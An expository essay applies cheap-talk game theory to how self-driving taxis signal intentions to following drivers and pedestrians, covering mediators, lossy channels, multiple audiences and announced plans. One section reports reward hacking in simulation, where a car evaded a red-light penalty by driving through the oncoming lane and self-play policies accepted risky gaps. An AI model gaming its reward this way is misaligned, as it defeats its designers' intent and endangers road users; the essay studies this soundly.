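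Ambrus and colleagues argue that an intermediary can appear to randomize while following a definite rule that depends on its exact bias, provided the others are slightly unsure of that bias. A company would therefore not have to randomize deliberately to falsify 13% of its vehicles' "high" reports.

*A strategic mediator who is biased in the same direction* (Mechtenberg and Münster, 2012) shows that an intermediary who leans the same way as the sender can also sometimes help, if it leans more strongly. Ivanov had shown that an intermediary with no bias, or with a weaker bias in the sender's direction, does not help. In the 2012 paper's example, the fact being reported can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. If the sender wants an action 0.6 above the truth, direct talk can at best separate 0 from the rest, and the average squared error is 0.5. Adding an intermediary who is probably honest, but has a one-in-ten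 chance of wanting an action one point too high, cuts the error to about 0.2. A sender who sees 0 no longer claims 1, because the intermediary might inflate the claim again. This works only if some information already gets through without the intermediary.

These results are mostly discouraging for a taxi firm. An intermediary reliably helps when its bias is opposite to the vehicle's, but a firm and its system will usually want extra room for the same reasons. A driver in traffic also does not choose which firm's taxi is ahead. If the system's bias is 0.30 and the firm's is 0.10 in the same direction, the driver learns nothing from messages passed through the firm's staff. A regulator could in principle require an intermediary with different incentives.

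### Where a system's aims come apart from its operator's

A driving system can acquire d without anyone intending it. Engineers usually train the system with a reward, a number that rises when the car does something they want and falls when it does something they don't, and the system learns whatever behaviour scores well. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from the observation that a hand-written reward can rarely capture everything its designer wants. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) cites earlier findings that such rewards in driving can produce a tolerance for risk, or a ranking of outcomes, that people would reject. Most of these rewards add every consideration into one total. In a plain sum, enough punctuality can offset some danger, even if the operator would never accept that trade.

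The Tartu project shows how this happens in practice. Sisask and colleagues penalised the car for crossing the stop line at a red light, but on their map the line spans only the lane entering the junction. The car learned to avoid the penalty by driving around the line through the oncoming lane. They inspected 110 of its red-light violations on CARLA, a standard driving simulator, and found this behaviour in about 16% of them. They attributed the other 84% to a difference between their rule and CARLA's for cars that had already crossed the line when the light changed, so only the 16% are evidence of a system pursuing something its designers did not want.

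The map did not distinguish stop signs from the more common yield signs, so the researchers chose not to penalise the car for driving past either. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched, the car had no other vehicle to deal with, and in another 24% it yielded but stopped in the wrong place. Both behaviours are roughly what its designers had asked for. In the remaining 14%, the car failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

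The rest of the reward is more directly relevant to bias. The car receives 0.25 for each waypoint it reaches and a tiny amount for every tenth of a second it keeps moving. Waiting ten seconds for a pedestrian therefore loses it at most 0.025 of the reward for moving, a tenth of the reward for one waypoint. The reward has no term for the delay or fright the car causes anyone else. An operator who loses business when its cars alarm people would care about both, so a system trained this way would probably have preferences further from road users' than the operator's are.

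Self-play, in which software learns to drive among copies of itself, can widen the gap. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained one group of policies, the networks that pick a car's movements, by rewarding them only for reaching a destination without crashing or leaving the road. These policies could drive aggressively, including through narrow gaps. They collided in 1.0% of test scenarios when driving among their own copies, and caused a collision in 2.1% when the other traffic replayed recorded human journeys. Adding 30 minutes of human driving data to the training cut the latter figure to 0.7% and made the policies more likely to wait for others to pass. The recorded traffic could not react, so the test may overstate how often real people would be hit. *SPACeR* (2025) treats the divergence from human behaviour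 as one of the main obstacles to putting self-play policies on real roads.

Part of that divergence can arise without any difference in aims, because a car that follows an unfamiliar convention confuses people even if its aims match theirs. Driving through a narrow gap is more like a difference in aims, because the car accepts a risk that the other driver would not have chosen. Training on human data reduces both problems, but it makes the system behave more like the average human driver, who also prefers that others make room.

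Operators and suppliers can also change a system's aims after training. Sisask and colleagues varied the reward weights during training and gave them to the network as inputs, so a single network can drive as if collisions mattered a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the weights it is given. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* mentions other methods for adjusting comfort or aggressiveness while the car is running. If a supplier shipped one setting to every fleet, each operator's departure d would be the difference between that setting and its own preference. An operator that chose its own setting could bring d close to zero.

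Removing the departure does not necessarily help road users. The repair method in *Repairing Reward Functions* has a person compare pairs of the system's behaviours, then corrects the reward wherever it was too high. If the taxi firm's managers made the comparisons, a successful repair would match the system's preferences to the firm's. In the earlier example, that would raise the bias from 0.02 to 0.10 and reduce the number of credible messages from five to two. If pedestrians and other drivers made the comparisons, the same method would tend to reduce the bias.

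These experiments were all run in simulation, and none measured how much room a system would prefer the driver behind to leave. They show that systems can depart from their designers' wishes and give some idea of the direction, but they do not provide a value for b.

### Whether a driving system has preferences at all

A sceptic might argue that it is a mistake to describe a driving system as wanting anything. The system has an objective that somebody wrote, and on this view a theory about people who distort the truth for their own benefit does not apply to it.

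The proof uses the sender's preferences only to work out which message it will send. This requires only that the system rank the possible responses consistently, have one best response for each value of t, and send the message that leads to the response it ranks highest. The boundaries are the same whether or not the system feels anything or intends to deceive anyone.

The objection is correct for some equipment. A brake light comes on when the car brakes, and would do so even if every driver ignored it. A fixed device like this has no bias in the relevant sense, however strongly the car's planner optimizes its objective. The theorem requires a system whose choice of message depends on how people respond. Training could produce such a system if the messages were among its actions and the simulated road users reacted to them.

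Even then, the bias b may be hard to infer from the written reward. The red-light trick came from a reward that looked sensible. An engineer could estimate b better by observing the system's choices. For example, the engineer could offer it different following distances in simulation, at the same level of urgency, and record which one it tried to bring about.

Those choices may not be consistent. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), which studies when to hand decisions to an AI system, assumes an agent that maximises expected utility but notes that this rarely holds in practice. Neural networks may behave differently in different contexts, and their preferences may be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

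A bias that varies with context is a milder problem. A system might have a bias of 0.02 on a dry road and 0.18 on a wet one. Both parties can see the rain, so the model applies separately to each case, with five messages on the dry road and two on the wet one. If the bias changed with something only the system could detect, the driver would not know how far to discount a message, and the model's assumption that the bias is common knowledge would fail.

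Circular preferences are a more serious problem for the theorem. If a system preferred a gap of 20 metres to 15, 27 to 20, and 15 to 27, it would have no best response among the three, and so no bias to put into the formula. The driver might still learn something from its messages, but the theorem would not give the number of credible messages.

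## Noise, intermediaries and several speakers or listeners

The partition result assumes one sender, one receiver and a message that always arrives intact. When one of these assumptions fails, the driver behind can sometimes learn more than the partition result allows, even though nobody can check the message and neither the system nor the driver can make a binding promise.

### A channel that loses messages

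Blume and colleagues studied a channel that usually delivers the message but occasionally replaces it with a random one, and the receiver can't tell when this has happened. They note that a channel that sometimes loses messages would work equally well. That version is easier to picture on a road. They trace the idea to a 1991 example by the economist Roger Myerson, in which a carrier pigeon arrives only half the time.

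At a bias of 0.10, the taxi has two credible messages on a perfect channel, and the driver leaves 0.15 or 0.65 in response. A third message, for taxis with urgency below 0.04, would not be credible. The driver would respond to it by leaving 0.02, but a taxi at 0.04 wants 0.14, so it would claim to belong to the next group up, which gets 0.18.

Now let the radio link lose one message in 126, and let the taxis use it as follows.

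- Below 0.04, the taxi sends nothing.
- Between 0.04 and 0.32, it sends "moderate", and the driver leaves 0.18.
- Above 0.32, it sends "high", and the driver leaves 0.66.

A driver who hears nothing is probably behind a taxi with hardly any urgency, but there is about a one-in-six chance that a more urgent taxi's message got lost. The driver therefore leaves 0.10 instead of 0.02. The taxi at 0.04 then has no reason to exaggerate, because its ideal of 0.14 is halfway between 0.10 and 0.18. Neither does the taxi at 0.32, because its ideal of 0.42 is halfway between 0.18 and the third response, 0.66.

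Residual variance falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300. Blume and colleagues split this change into three parts. The finer division of the scale would by itself reduce the variance by 0.0028, but lost messages add back about 0.0004 and the driver's uncertainty about what silence means adds another 0.0015.

Some small amount of noise provably helps at almost every bias below 1/2. The exceptions are 1/8, 1/18, 1/32 and the rest of the series 1/(2N²), where no scheme can improve on the ordinary equilibrium. Between 1/4 and 1/2, where a noiseless channel conveys nothing, any amount of noise short of total loss helps. When the parties have the same aims, noise only does harm.

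### A neutral mediator

A third party can add the noise on purpose. In *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) analysed a mediator who hears the sender's report in private and then recommends an action, which the receiver is free to ignore. The mediator is committed to a fixed rule that both sides know, but has no stake in the outcome.

A mediator who only relays the report, or makes it coarser, adds nothing, because the system could have sent the coarser message itself. To help, the mediator has to randomise. At a bias of 0.20, the best rule is to recommend 0.20 whenever the taxi reports an urgency below 0.2. For higher reports, the mediator recommends 0.60 fifteen times in sixteen and 0.20 the other time. The taxis that lead to a recommendation of 0.20 have an average urgency of exactly 0.20, so the driver is content to follow it. For a taxi with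 an urgency of 0.2, the ideal action is 0.40, halfway between the two recommendations, so both suit it equally well.

No mediator can do better than this. Goltsman and colleagues showed that the driver's error depends only on the bias and on how well the taxi with no urgency at all does. In the standard case the relation is

residual variance = (b(1 − b) + L₀)/3

where L₀ is the square of the distance by which that taxi misses its ideal. The formula combines two requirements. The driver must always want to leave the recommended amount, which ties the residual variance to how much the recommendations vary. The system must never gain from a false report, which fixes how its loss changes as urgency rises. Together these leave only L₀ open.

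The formula also covers direct talk. In the four-interval equilibrium at a bias of 0.04, the outcome for a taxi with no urgency is 0.035 away from its ideal, and the formula gives the same residual variance as before, 0.0132. Since L₀ cannot be negative, the smallest possible residual variance is b(1 − b)/3 for any bias up to 1/2. A channel that loses messages at the right rate also reaches this minimum.

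| Bias | Residual variance, one clean message | Residual variance, best mediator | Loss rate with the same result | Driver's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0132 | 0.0128 | 0.2% | 5.7 m in both cases |
| 0.10 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.8% | 8.8 m, down to 8.7 m |
| 0.20 | 0.061 | 0.053 | 6.3% | 12.3 m, down to 11.5 m |
| 0.30 | 0.083 (no information) | 0.070 | 13.5% | 14.4 m, down to 13.2 m |

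Slightly more information can therefore be conveyed than the number of intervals suggests. For a small bias, a mediator hardly improves on direct talk. The bottom row matches what a taxi firm with an opposing bias achieved by falsifying some of its vehicles' "high" reports, but a lossy channel achieves this without needing a firm with the right bias.

If the driver's car can also send messages, the two vehicles can sometimes do without the mediator. Goltsman and colleagues describe a scheme by the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan. At a bias of 0.10, the taxi first says whether its urgency is above 0.2. At the same time, the two cars exchange random numbers that determine whether the conversation ends, which happens with probability 4/9. If the taxi said "below", the driver leaves 0.10. If it said "above" and the conversation ends, the driver leaves 0.60. If it said "above" and the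 conversation continues, the taxi adds whether its urgency is above 0.4, and the driver leaves 0.30 or 0.70.

A taxi at 0.2 does best with a response of 0.30. If it claims to be above the line, it might get 0.30, but it might also get 0.60, and this risk makes claiming to be below the line just as attractive. The residual variance is 0.030, the same as with the best mediator. The method works up to a bias of 1/8. Above that, even the largest possible overshoot is too small to deter exaggeration. Goltsman and colleagues proved that for biases between 1/8 and 1/2, no conversation with a fixed number of rounds can match the mediator. At 1/2, neither a conversation nor a mediator conveys any information.

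If the recommendation were binding, so that the following car's cruise control had to obey it, the best rule would need no randomness. It would give the taxi whatever gap it asked for, up to a cap of 1 − b. At a bias of 0.20, the average squared error would be 0.029, compared with 0.053 for advice the driver can ignore.

### Could a radio link or a roadside unit do this?

An ordinary radio link would work poorly as the noisy channel in this scheme. The taxi wants the driver to hear "high", so it has a reason to repeat the message, and sending it twice cuts the loss rate from 1 in 126 to about 1 in 16,000. The scheme also requires that the driver can't tell a lost "high" from low urgency. If vehicles transmit on a regular schedule, or the receiver can detect corrupted messages, the driver knows when a message has been lost.

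The loss rate would also have to stay within narrow limits. At a bias of 0.10, the three-message scheme is worse than a clean channel once the link loses more than about one message in 40. Distance, weather and passing lorries could easily raise the loss rate above that level, and the driver would have to know the rate to interpret silence correctly.

A roadside unit could follow the mediator's rule exactly if it were independent of the taxi firms and its owner published the rule and kept to it. But at a bias of 0.20, the unit would tell one in sixteen drivers behind an urgent taxi to leave a small gap, to cut the typical error by less than a metre. Squared losses average that error in with the others, but a road authority would have to defend the instruction after a collision, so it seems very unlikely to agree to the rule.

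### When the disagreement changes with the facts

So far, the system's ideal gap has been larger than the driver's by a fixed amount. This bias could instead depend on urgency. When the car is about to brake hard, the system's ideal gap may be larger than the one the driver would leave. When the car is cruising, it may be smaller, to keep other cars from cutting in. At some urgency in between, the two gaps are equal.

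Gordon proved in 2010 that such a game can have equilibria with infinitely many intervals. The condition is called outward bias. As Blume and colleagues describe it, the sender with the lowest value must want less than the receiver, and the sender with the highest value must want more.

In the interval formula, U = L + 4b, b is now the bias at the boundary between the two intervals. Near the point of agreement this bias is almost zero, so neighbouring intervals can be almost equal in length and arbitrarily short.

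For example, suppose the bias is (t − 0.5)/8. The parties then agree at 0.5 and differ by 0.0625 at either end. One equilibrium has boundaries at 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, each half as far from 0.5 as the last, and the boundaries below 0.5 mirror these. At 0.75 the bias is 1/32, and the interval above is longer than the one below by 1/8, as the formula requires. The residual variance is 0.003. A constant bias of the same typical size, about 0.036, would allow four messages and leave nearly four times as much residual variance.

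Even infinitely many messages do not reveal everything, because the top and bottom intervals in the example each cover a quarter of the scale. The direction of the disagreement also affects how many messages are credible. If the system instead wanted more room than the driver at low urgency and less at high urgency, by the same amounts, at most five messages would be credible.

Munif, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this to electricity in *Pricing for Information Revelation in Demand Response*. Households report how much they value power at a given hour, and a regulated company decides how much each will use. A household ignores the cost its consumption imposes on the grid, so the more it values power, the more the amount it wants exceeds the amount the company would choose for it. The price per unit reduces the amount the household wants.

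By setting the price before households know their needs, the company can move the point of agreement. The number of credible messages has no upper limit if that point falls within the range of possible valuations, and is finite otherwise. Munif and colleagues warn that the number of messages is a poor measure of what the company learns, and they choose the price that minimises the average squared bias. In their simulations, this price recovered most of the benefit of full information, provided that households settled on informative equilibria.

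A household pays for the power it receives, not for what it reports, so its reports remain cheap talk. Engineers could try the same with a self-driving taxi by training its driving system with a small penalty for every metre of road that other drivers leave empty behind the taxi.

### One announcement to two listeners

A roof display can reach several people at once, which changes what the system can credibly tell each of them. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analyses a sender who knows which of two facts is true and addresses two listeners, each with two possible actions. When both listeners hear the same message, the sender has to weigh what a lie would gain from one against what it would lose with the other.

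Addressing two listeners in public rather than in private can make a sender more or less credible. Farrell and Gibbons describe a firm that wants its bond raters to think it is profitable and its union to think it is not. Neither would believe the firm in private, but in public its incentives to overstate and understate its profits offset each other, so it may be believed. They call this mutual discipline. In the opposite case, subversion, a sender who would be honest with one listener in private loses credibility when a second is listening. A sender who would be honest with each listener separately is always credible with both together.

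Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, extended the analysis to the Crawford-Sobel model. When the sender messages each listener privately, each exchange works as if the other listener did not exist. If the sender cares equally about both responses, a public announcement works as if there were one listener whose bias is the average of the two.

At the taxi's crossing, let t be the time until the taxi stops, on a scale from 0 to 1. The pedestrian decides how long to wait before stepping out, and the driver behind decides how long to wait before braking. Both would choose t if they knew it. The system's objective favors wide margins, so it has a bias of +0.3 toward the pedestrian, who should wait longer, and −0.3 toward the driver, who should brake sooner.

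Either one is above 1/4, so private messages convey nothing. The system would tell the pedestrian that it needs longer to stop, tell the driver that it is stopping sooner, and neither would believe it. If it shows both of them a single time r and they believe it, its total loss is

(r − t − 0.3)² + (r − t + 0.3)² = 2(r − t)² + 0.18

The loss is smallest when r equals t, so the system reports the exact time and both can rely on it. The outcome with each of them is still 0.3 away from the system's ideal.

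The result depends on the system giving both listeners equal weight. With squared losses, Goltsman and Pavlov show that the effective bias is a weighted average of the system's biases relative to the two listeners. If the system gives twice as much weight to the pedestrian's response as to the driver's, the effective bias is 0.1 and only two messages are credible. Above a ratio of 11 to 1, no message is credible. A system that puts the pedestrian's safety far ahead of the car behind would therefore have a less believable countdown, though that priority would be admirable in most respects.

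The pedestrian also has to know that there is a car behind the taxi and that its driver can see the same display. On an empty road the bias is 0.3, and she can learn nothing from the countdown. If the taxi had a separate rear screen, she could not be sure that the driver saw the same number. The model also assumes that each listener cares only about their own action and the fact, which is doubtful if the pedestrian is watching whether the second car slows down.

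Public messages can also convey less than private ones. If the system had no bias toward the pedestrian and a bias of 0.5 toward the driver, it could tell the pedestrian the exact time in private. In a public message, the average bias of 0.25 would apply, and neither of them would learn anything. Waymo's four-sided exit icon is a public message, while its rear-facing boarding icon is closer to a private one.

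Combining public and private messages can work better than using either alone. In one of Goltsman and Pavlov's examples, the sender agrees with the first listener, while the second wants a response 0.25 above the sender's ideal. At the crossing, the pedestrian is the first listener and the driver is the second. The taxi tells both of them whether it will stop before or after 0.73. If it will stop after, it also tells the pedestrian the exact time in private. If it will stop before, it tells her nothing more, even though it has no reason to mislead her. Giving her the exact time only in the later case makes announcing a later stop more beneficial for the taxi, which offsets its incentive to tell the driver it will stop sooner. The taxi's expected loss is 0.129, compared with 0.135 using only public messages and 0.146 using only private ones.

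An extra listener can also raise the average bias. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* by Tang and Ogaku (2025) applies the same rule to people who talk in front of witnesses whose opinions they care about. In their model the biases all point the same way, and adding one witness to a two-person conversation never makes the speaker more precise. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* by Battaglini and Makarov reports a laboratory experiment in which adding a second audience changed how the sender communicated with the first.

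### Several vehicles reporting one hazard

Radio also lets a driver hear about the same hazard from more than one vehicle. Suppose two taxis have detected a patch of ice, and each reports how much the driver should slow down. Both want the driver to slow down more than the driver would choose to.

If the driver acts on the lower of the two reports, neither taxi gains by lying when the other is honest. If one exaggerates, the driver still acts on the other's honest report. If one understates, the driver slows less than that taxi wants. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) show in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* that this works whenever the biases point in the same direction, however large they are.

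If two vehicles have opposed biases, one wanting more slowing and the other less, full honesty is possible only if the sizes of their biases add up to no more than half the scale. Biases of +0.2 and −0.2 meet this condition, but +0.3 and −0.3 do not. Two speakers with opposite biases of 0.3 therefore cannot make each other fully credible to one listener, although one speaker can be fully credible to two listeners with those biases.

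Even when the biases pass the test, the driver may have to behave strangely. Suppose the biases are +0.2 and −0.2, and the first vehicle reports 0.5 while the second reports 0.3. To ensure that neither could have gained by lying, the driver has to respond with at least 0.7 or at most 0.1, which is far from both reports.

Battaglini (1999), in a draft of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, objected to such equilibria for this reason. He also showed that, on a single scale, full honesty breaks down if there is even a tiny chance that a sender has misperceived the facts. When two sensors disagree, the cause is probably just an error, so the driver has no reason to trust the lower report every time. Once the driver gives the higher report some weight, a sensor can again gain by exaggerating.

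Cross-checking works better when the hazard has more than one dimension. Battaglini (2002) proves that several senders can then usually reveal everything, however large the conflict of interest. Say a branch has fallen into the road, and the driver must choose both a speed and a position in the lane. The taxi ahead wants the driver to go slower but doesn't care about the position. A bus in the next lane wants the driver to keep further away from it but doesn't care about the speed. The driver can ask the taxi which side of the lane is blocked and the bus how far ahead the branch is. Neither gains by lying, because its answer affects only the choice it doesn't care about.

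The biases do not have to line up exactly with speed and position, as long as they point in different directions. Each sender can then report along the line where its interests match the driver's. The 1999 draft adds that the senders do not need to know each other's biases, and that the method still works despite small errors of perception.

Ambrus and Takahashi found a weakness in Battaglini's construction, which lets the facts take any value. Real ranges have limits, so two reports can together imply a combination that cannot occur. In their example, one adviser's figure for schools and another's for the military add up to more than the total budget. The policymaker still has to choose a response, and if the advisers' biases are large and differ in direction, there may be no response that deters both from lying.

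They also tested a stricter requirement, that two nearly identical reports should lead to a response close to both. This seems reasonable for vehicles, whose measurements never match exactly. Under this requirement, if the range is two-dimensional with a smooth edge, biases of any size make full honesty impossible unless they point the same way. Some information still usually gets through, even when the biases are very large, as long as they are not exactly opposed.

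All these results also assume that the senders do not coordinate. Two taxis that run the same software for the same firm could both exaggerate by the same amount, so acting on the lower report would not protect the listener. *Monotonic Cheap Talk* by Lu (2018) describes simpler equilibria that can withstand collusion, but they are never fully honest. Two reports of ice from the same fleet may be little more useful to a driver than one, whereas a second report from a rival's car or a city bus would be much more useful.

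## Announcing an intention to someone who must go or wait

In the Crawford-Sobel model, the sender's message is about a fact, and the listener can respond by degrees, as the driver behind does when choosing a following distance. A pedestrian at the kerb can only go or wait. Many of the messages she sees, such as the icon Waymo's taxis show when they yield, announce what the vehicle is about to do, and the system can still do something else after sending them. Both differences affect how much she can believe.

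### Two options and a two-word message

Suppose the taxi, at its present speed, will reach the crossing in T seconds, and every value of T from 0 to 10 is equally likely. The pedestrian gains T − 5 by crossing and nothing by waiting, so she would cross if she knew she had more than 5 seconds. Five seconds is about right for a two-lane street. Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, assume a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second and lanes 3.75 metres wide, so crossing two lanes takes 5.4 seconds. The system values her crossing at T − 7, which allows a wider margin.

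If she always knew T, she would gain 1.25 on average. If she knew nothing, she would gain 0 whether she crossed or waited, because the average gap is exactly 5 seconds.

Now suppose the taxi shows either "long gap" or "short gap". The system shows "long" when T is above 7. The average gap is then 8.5 seconds, so she crosses and gains 3.5. After "short" the average is 3.5 seconds, so she waits. She does what the system prefers in every case, so it has no reason to misreport. "Long" appears three times in ten, so the message is worth 1.05 to her, or 84% of the value of full information.

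A third message would add nothing, because the system would always pick whichever message was likeliest to produce the option it preferred. Having only two messages loses little here because she only needs to know whether to go. With a graded response, the same bias of a fifth of the scale does much more damage, since even the best equilibrium removes only 27% of the driver's squared error. In that model, a bias of a quarter of the scale leaves the taxi unable to communicate anything credibly. In this example, the two words remain credible wherever the system's threshold lies between 0 and 10 seconds, although they become less useful as it moves away from hers. At a threshold of 9 seconds, their value is 0.45.

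The missing 0.20 comes from gaps of 5 to 7 seconds, when she waits but would rather have crossed. Suppose the system's bias ran the other way, so that it valued her crossing at T − 3. It would show "long" for any gap above 3 seconds, the average such gap would be 6.5 seconds, and she would cross. The message would again be worth 1.05, but the loss would come from gaps of 3 to 5 seconds, when the taxi arrives before she has reached the far side.

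The two losses are equal only because the example treats a second too few as no worse than a second to spare. If each missing second counted five times as much, the hasty system's message would be worth 0.25 to her, while the cautious system's would still be worth 1.05. If it counted more than about six times as much, she would wait even when the hasty system sent "long". A cautious system can therefore remain believable with a bias that would make a hasty one useless.

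As in the graded model, the listener can be better or worse off when training makes a system deviate from what its operator wants. Suppose the taxi firm wants her to cross at 6 seconds. Her loss would rise from 0.05 to 0.20 if the system's training added a second, and would disappear if the training subtracted one.

### When the system does not know who is reading

So far the system has had this pedestrian's threshold, 5 seconds. A runner needs less, and someone with a walking frame may need 9. Suppose now that thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 10 seconds, that the system can't tell pedestrians apart, and that its objective is for each pedestrian to allow 2 seconds more than she would choose.

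A pedestrian who expects a gap of m seconds crosses if her own threshold is below m. The message therefore determines the share of pedestrians who cross, which can take any value. Averaged over all pedestrians, the best m is T for them and T − 2 for the system, and each side's loss grows with the square of m's distance from its best value. This is again the standard Crawford-Sobel case, with a bias of 0.2.

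Two messages are still credible, but the boundary between them moves to 9 seconds. Pedestrians expect 4.5 seconds after "short" and 9.5 after "long". At the boundary, the system's ideal is 7 seconds, halfway between those expectations. The message provides only 27% of what full information would add, compared with 84% when the system knew its listener.

Having two options weakens the limit mainly when the system has rough information about what the person in front of it needs. A system whose cameras can recognise a walking frame, and that adjusts its message to suit, is close to the first example, while a roof display that shows everyone on the pavement the same message is closer to the second.

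### Two tests for an announced plan

The gap in these examples is fixed before the taxi shows anything, whereas "I am stopping" describes a choice the system has yet to carry out. Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, point out that only the receiver acts after the message in Crawford and Sobel's model, and they analyse games in which both parties act after it.

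Economists apply two tests to an announced plan. It is self-committing if a speaker who expects to be believed would want to carry it out. It is self-signalling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only when it is true. Let g be the speaker's payoff, a the announced plan and r(a) the listener's best response to it. Baliga and Morris call a plan self-committing if

g(a, r(a)) > g(a′, r(a)) for every other plan a′

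and call the whole game self-signalling if, for every plan a,

g(a, r(a)) > g(a, c) for every other response c

Under the first condition, the speaker gains nothing by departing from the plan once the listener believes it. Under the second, the speaker wants the listener to respond to what it will actually do, whatever that is.

Joseph Farrell argued in the 1980s that it was enough for an announcement to be self-committing, meaning that a speaker who expects to be believed does best by keeping her word. Robert Aumann disagreed in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), and Farrell and Rabin illustrate his objection with two hunters. If both hunt stag, each gets 9. If both hunt rabbits, each gets 7. If they split up, the stag hunter gets nothing and the rabbit hunter gets 8. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to join her gets more from stag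 than from rabbits. But a hunter who plans to catch rabbits also wants the other to hunt stag, since she then gets 8 instead of 7. She would therefore make the promise whichever animal she planned to hunt. Farrell and Rabin accept the logic but suspect that talk would still help the two hunt stag together.

### "I am stopping" and "I am going"

Suppose the taxi and the pedestrian reach the crossing together. She wants to cross if it stops and to wait if it goes. The table gives the taxi's delay in seconds.

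| | Pedestrian crosses | Pedestrian waits |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi stops | 6 | Standoff |
| Taxi goes | Collision | 0 |

Both announcements are self-committing. If she believes "I am going", she waits, so the taxi does best by going. If she believes "I am stopping", she crosses, so the taxi does best by stopping.

Whether they are also self-signalling depends on the taxi's delay in a standoff, when it has stopped and she is still on the kerb. If both hesitate for h seconds, and the taxi then goes first with probability p and otherwise gives way, the standoff delays it by h + 6(1 − p) seconds on average.

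If hesitation lasts 4 seconds and the taxi has an even chance of going first, a standoff delays the taxi by 7 seconds on average, which is worse than giving way. The taxi then benefits from her knowing its intention, whether it is going to stop or go, so both messages pass the test.

With 2 seconds of hesitation, the loss from a standoff is only 5. A taxi that is going to stop would now rather she stayed on the kerb, because it might still get through first, so it would like her to believe falsely that it is going. A taxi that is driving on still has no reason to say "I am stopping", since it does not want her in the road, but a taxi that is stopping does not want to say it either.

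In that second case, the taxi wants her to wait whatever it plans to do. Baliga and Morris proved that when the listener has two options and every possible sender always prefers the same one, no equilibrium conveys any information. If one message made her more likely to wait, every taxi would send it. They also give an example in which a third option lets the sender convey some information, though they call such communication very fragile. A pedestrian who can also edge forward off the kerb might therefore learn a little.

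A small change in payoffs can determine whether an announcement is credible. In their main example, two firms consider investing in new software, which returns 100 to each if both invest. One firm privately knows whether its own cost is 90 or 110. If each firm's investment lowers the other's payoff by 1, the informed firm announces its cost honestly, and both invest when that cost is low. If each firm's investment instead raises the other's payoff by 1, a high-cost firm never invests but still wants its partner to, so it claims that its cost is low. The partner therefore ignores the announcement, and neither firm invests.

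In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, Duffy and Feltovich (2000) had students play Chicken, a game much like the taxi's second case. They played ten rounds against changing partners, and one player in each pair announced a plan first. In terms of the crossing, players got 70 each if both yielded and 40 each if both went. If only one yielded, that player got 50 and the other got 80. A standoff, in which both yielded, was therefore better for a player than yielding alone. Senders told the truth 54% of the time, compared with 89% in a version of the stag hunt whose messages pass both tests. Of those who announced the equivalent of "I am going", only 43% went.

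That supports the second test, but players risked very little by bluffing in this game. If both went, each lost 10 points compared with yielding alone, which is far less serious than a collision. Listeners also yielded 62% of the time after a promise to yield and 30% after a threat to go, the opposite of what would have benefited them if they had believed the messages. Some seem to have been rewarding the promise or punishing the threat, although the difference was not statistically significant.

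### Why a taxi that can stop might still announce that it is going

A taxi can pass both tests without being honest about its situation. Suppose some taxis are on ice and can't stop in time, while others can, and only the system can detect which. If "I am going" makes pedestrians wait, the taxis that could stop will show it too, because they lose nothing by going first and 6 seconds by giving way. A pedestrian is right to wait, since all the taxis go, but she can't learn from the message whether a taxi is on ice.

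For full honesty, Baliga and Morris also require each sender's announced plan to be the one it would choose if it could commit to any plan and let the listener respond. A taxi that can stop would have to prefer to give way rather than go first.

Training could produce that preference. Suppose the reward includes a penalty equivalent to 10 seconds for driving past someone waiting at a crossing when the taxi could have stopped. Giving way, at 6 seconds, is now the better option. Taxis that can stop announce that they will and then do, taxis that can't stop because of ice announce that they are going, and the pedestrian can believe both announcements. If the penalty also applies when the taxi drives on after a standoff, it removes most of the taxi's incentive to enter one.

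A difference between the system and its operator has an all-or-nothing effect on credibility here. If the firm's managers would set the penalty at 10 seconds and the trained system behaves as if it were 7, the messages are as credible as before. If the system behaves as if it were 5, going first carries a smaller penalty than giving way, and a taxi that can stop will announce that it is going. In the graded model, by contrast, any increase in a small bias makes the messages less informative.

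The pedestrian can also announce a plan, by waving the taxi through or putting a foot in the road. Farrell and Rabin consider two people with opposed preferences who both speak. Each message may be credible by itself, but if both say "I am going", the messages cancel out, much as when two people dodge the same way on a pavement. They cite experiments on a similar game in which players coordinated much less well when both could talk than when only one could. They suggest that a rigid convention may work better than conversation when it is unclear who is in charge. A law that gives pedestrians priority at crossings is such a convention, and where everyone follows it, the taxi's display matters less.

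### Playing chicken with a vehicle that always yields

Researchers had already applied the game of chicken to these encounters, mostly without any displays. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) argues that even where pedestrians have priority, they give way to human drivers because any driver might be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car that reliably brakes for people removes that fear, so pedestrians can cross in front of it with impunity as long as it has room to stop. In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, he says that for the passenger, it would be like driving through a street full of unaccompanied five-year-olds.

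Michieli and Badia reach a similar conclusion with a different order of moves. In their model, the pedestrian first decides whether to step out, and the car then decides whether to brake. She reasons backwards from the car's decision and steps out whenever she expects that it can stop and will prefer to. An earlier announcement from the car of "I am going" does not change what it will prefer once she is in front of it.

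A reputation for yielding therefore makes "I am going" hard to believe from any distance at which the taxi could still stop, but it makes "I am stopping" more credible. A taxi that never goes first after a standoff (p = 0) always loses from a standoff, so it always benefits when the pedestrian knows that it is giving way.

In *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, Camara and Fox (2022) use their Sequential Chicken model, in which a pedestrian and a vehicle move along two crossing paths made of squares. On each turn, both simultaneously choose whether to advance one square or two. Each loses a little for every turn that passes and a great deal if they collide. Camara and Fox solve the game backwards from the point of collision, treating each turn as a small game of chicken whose payoffs are the values of the positions that might follow. Neither side can communicate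 except by its visible speed.

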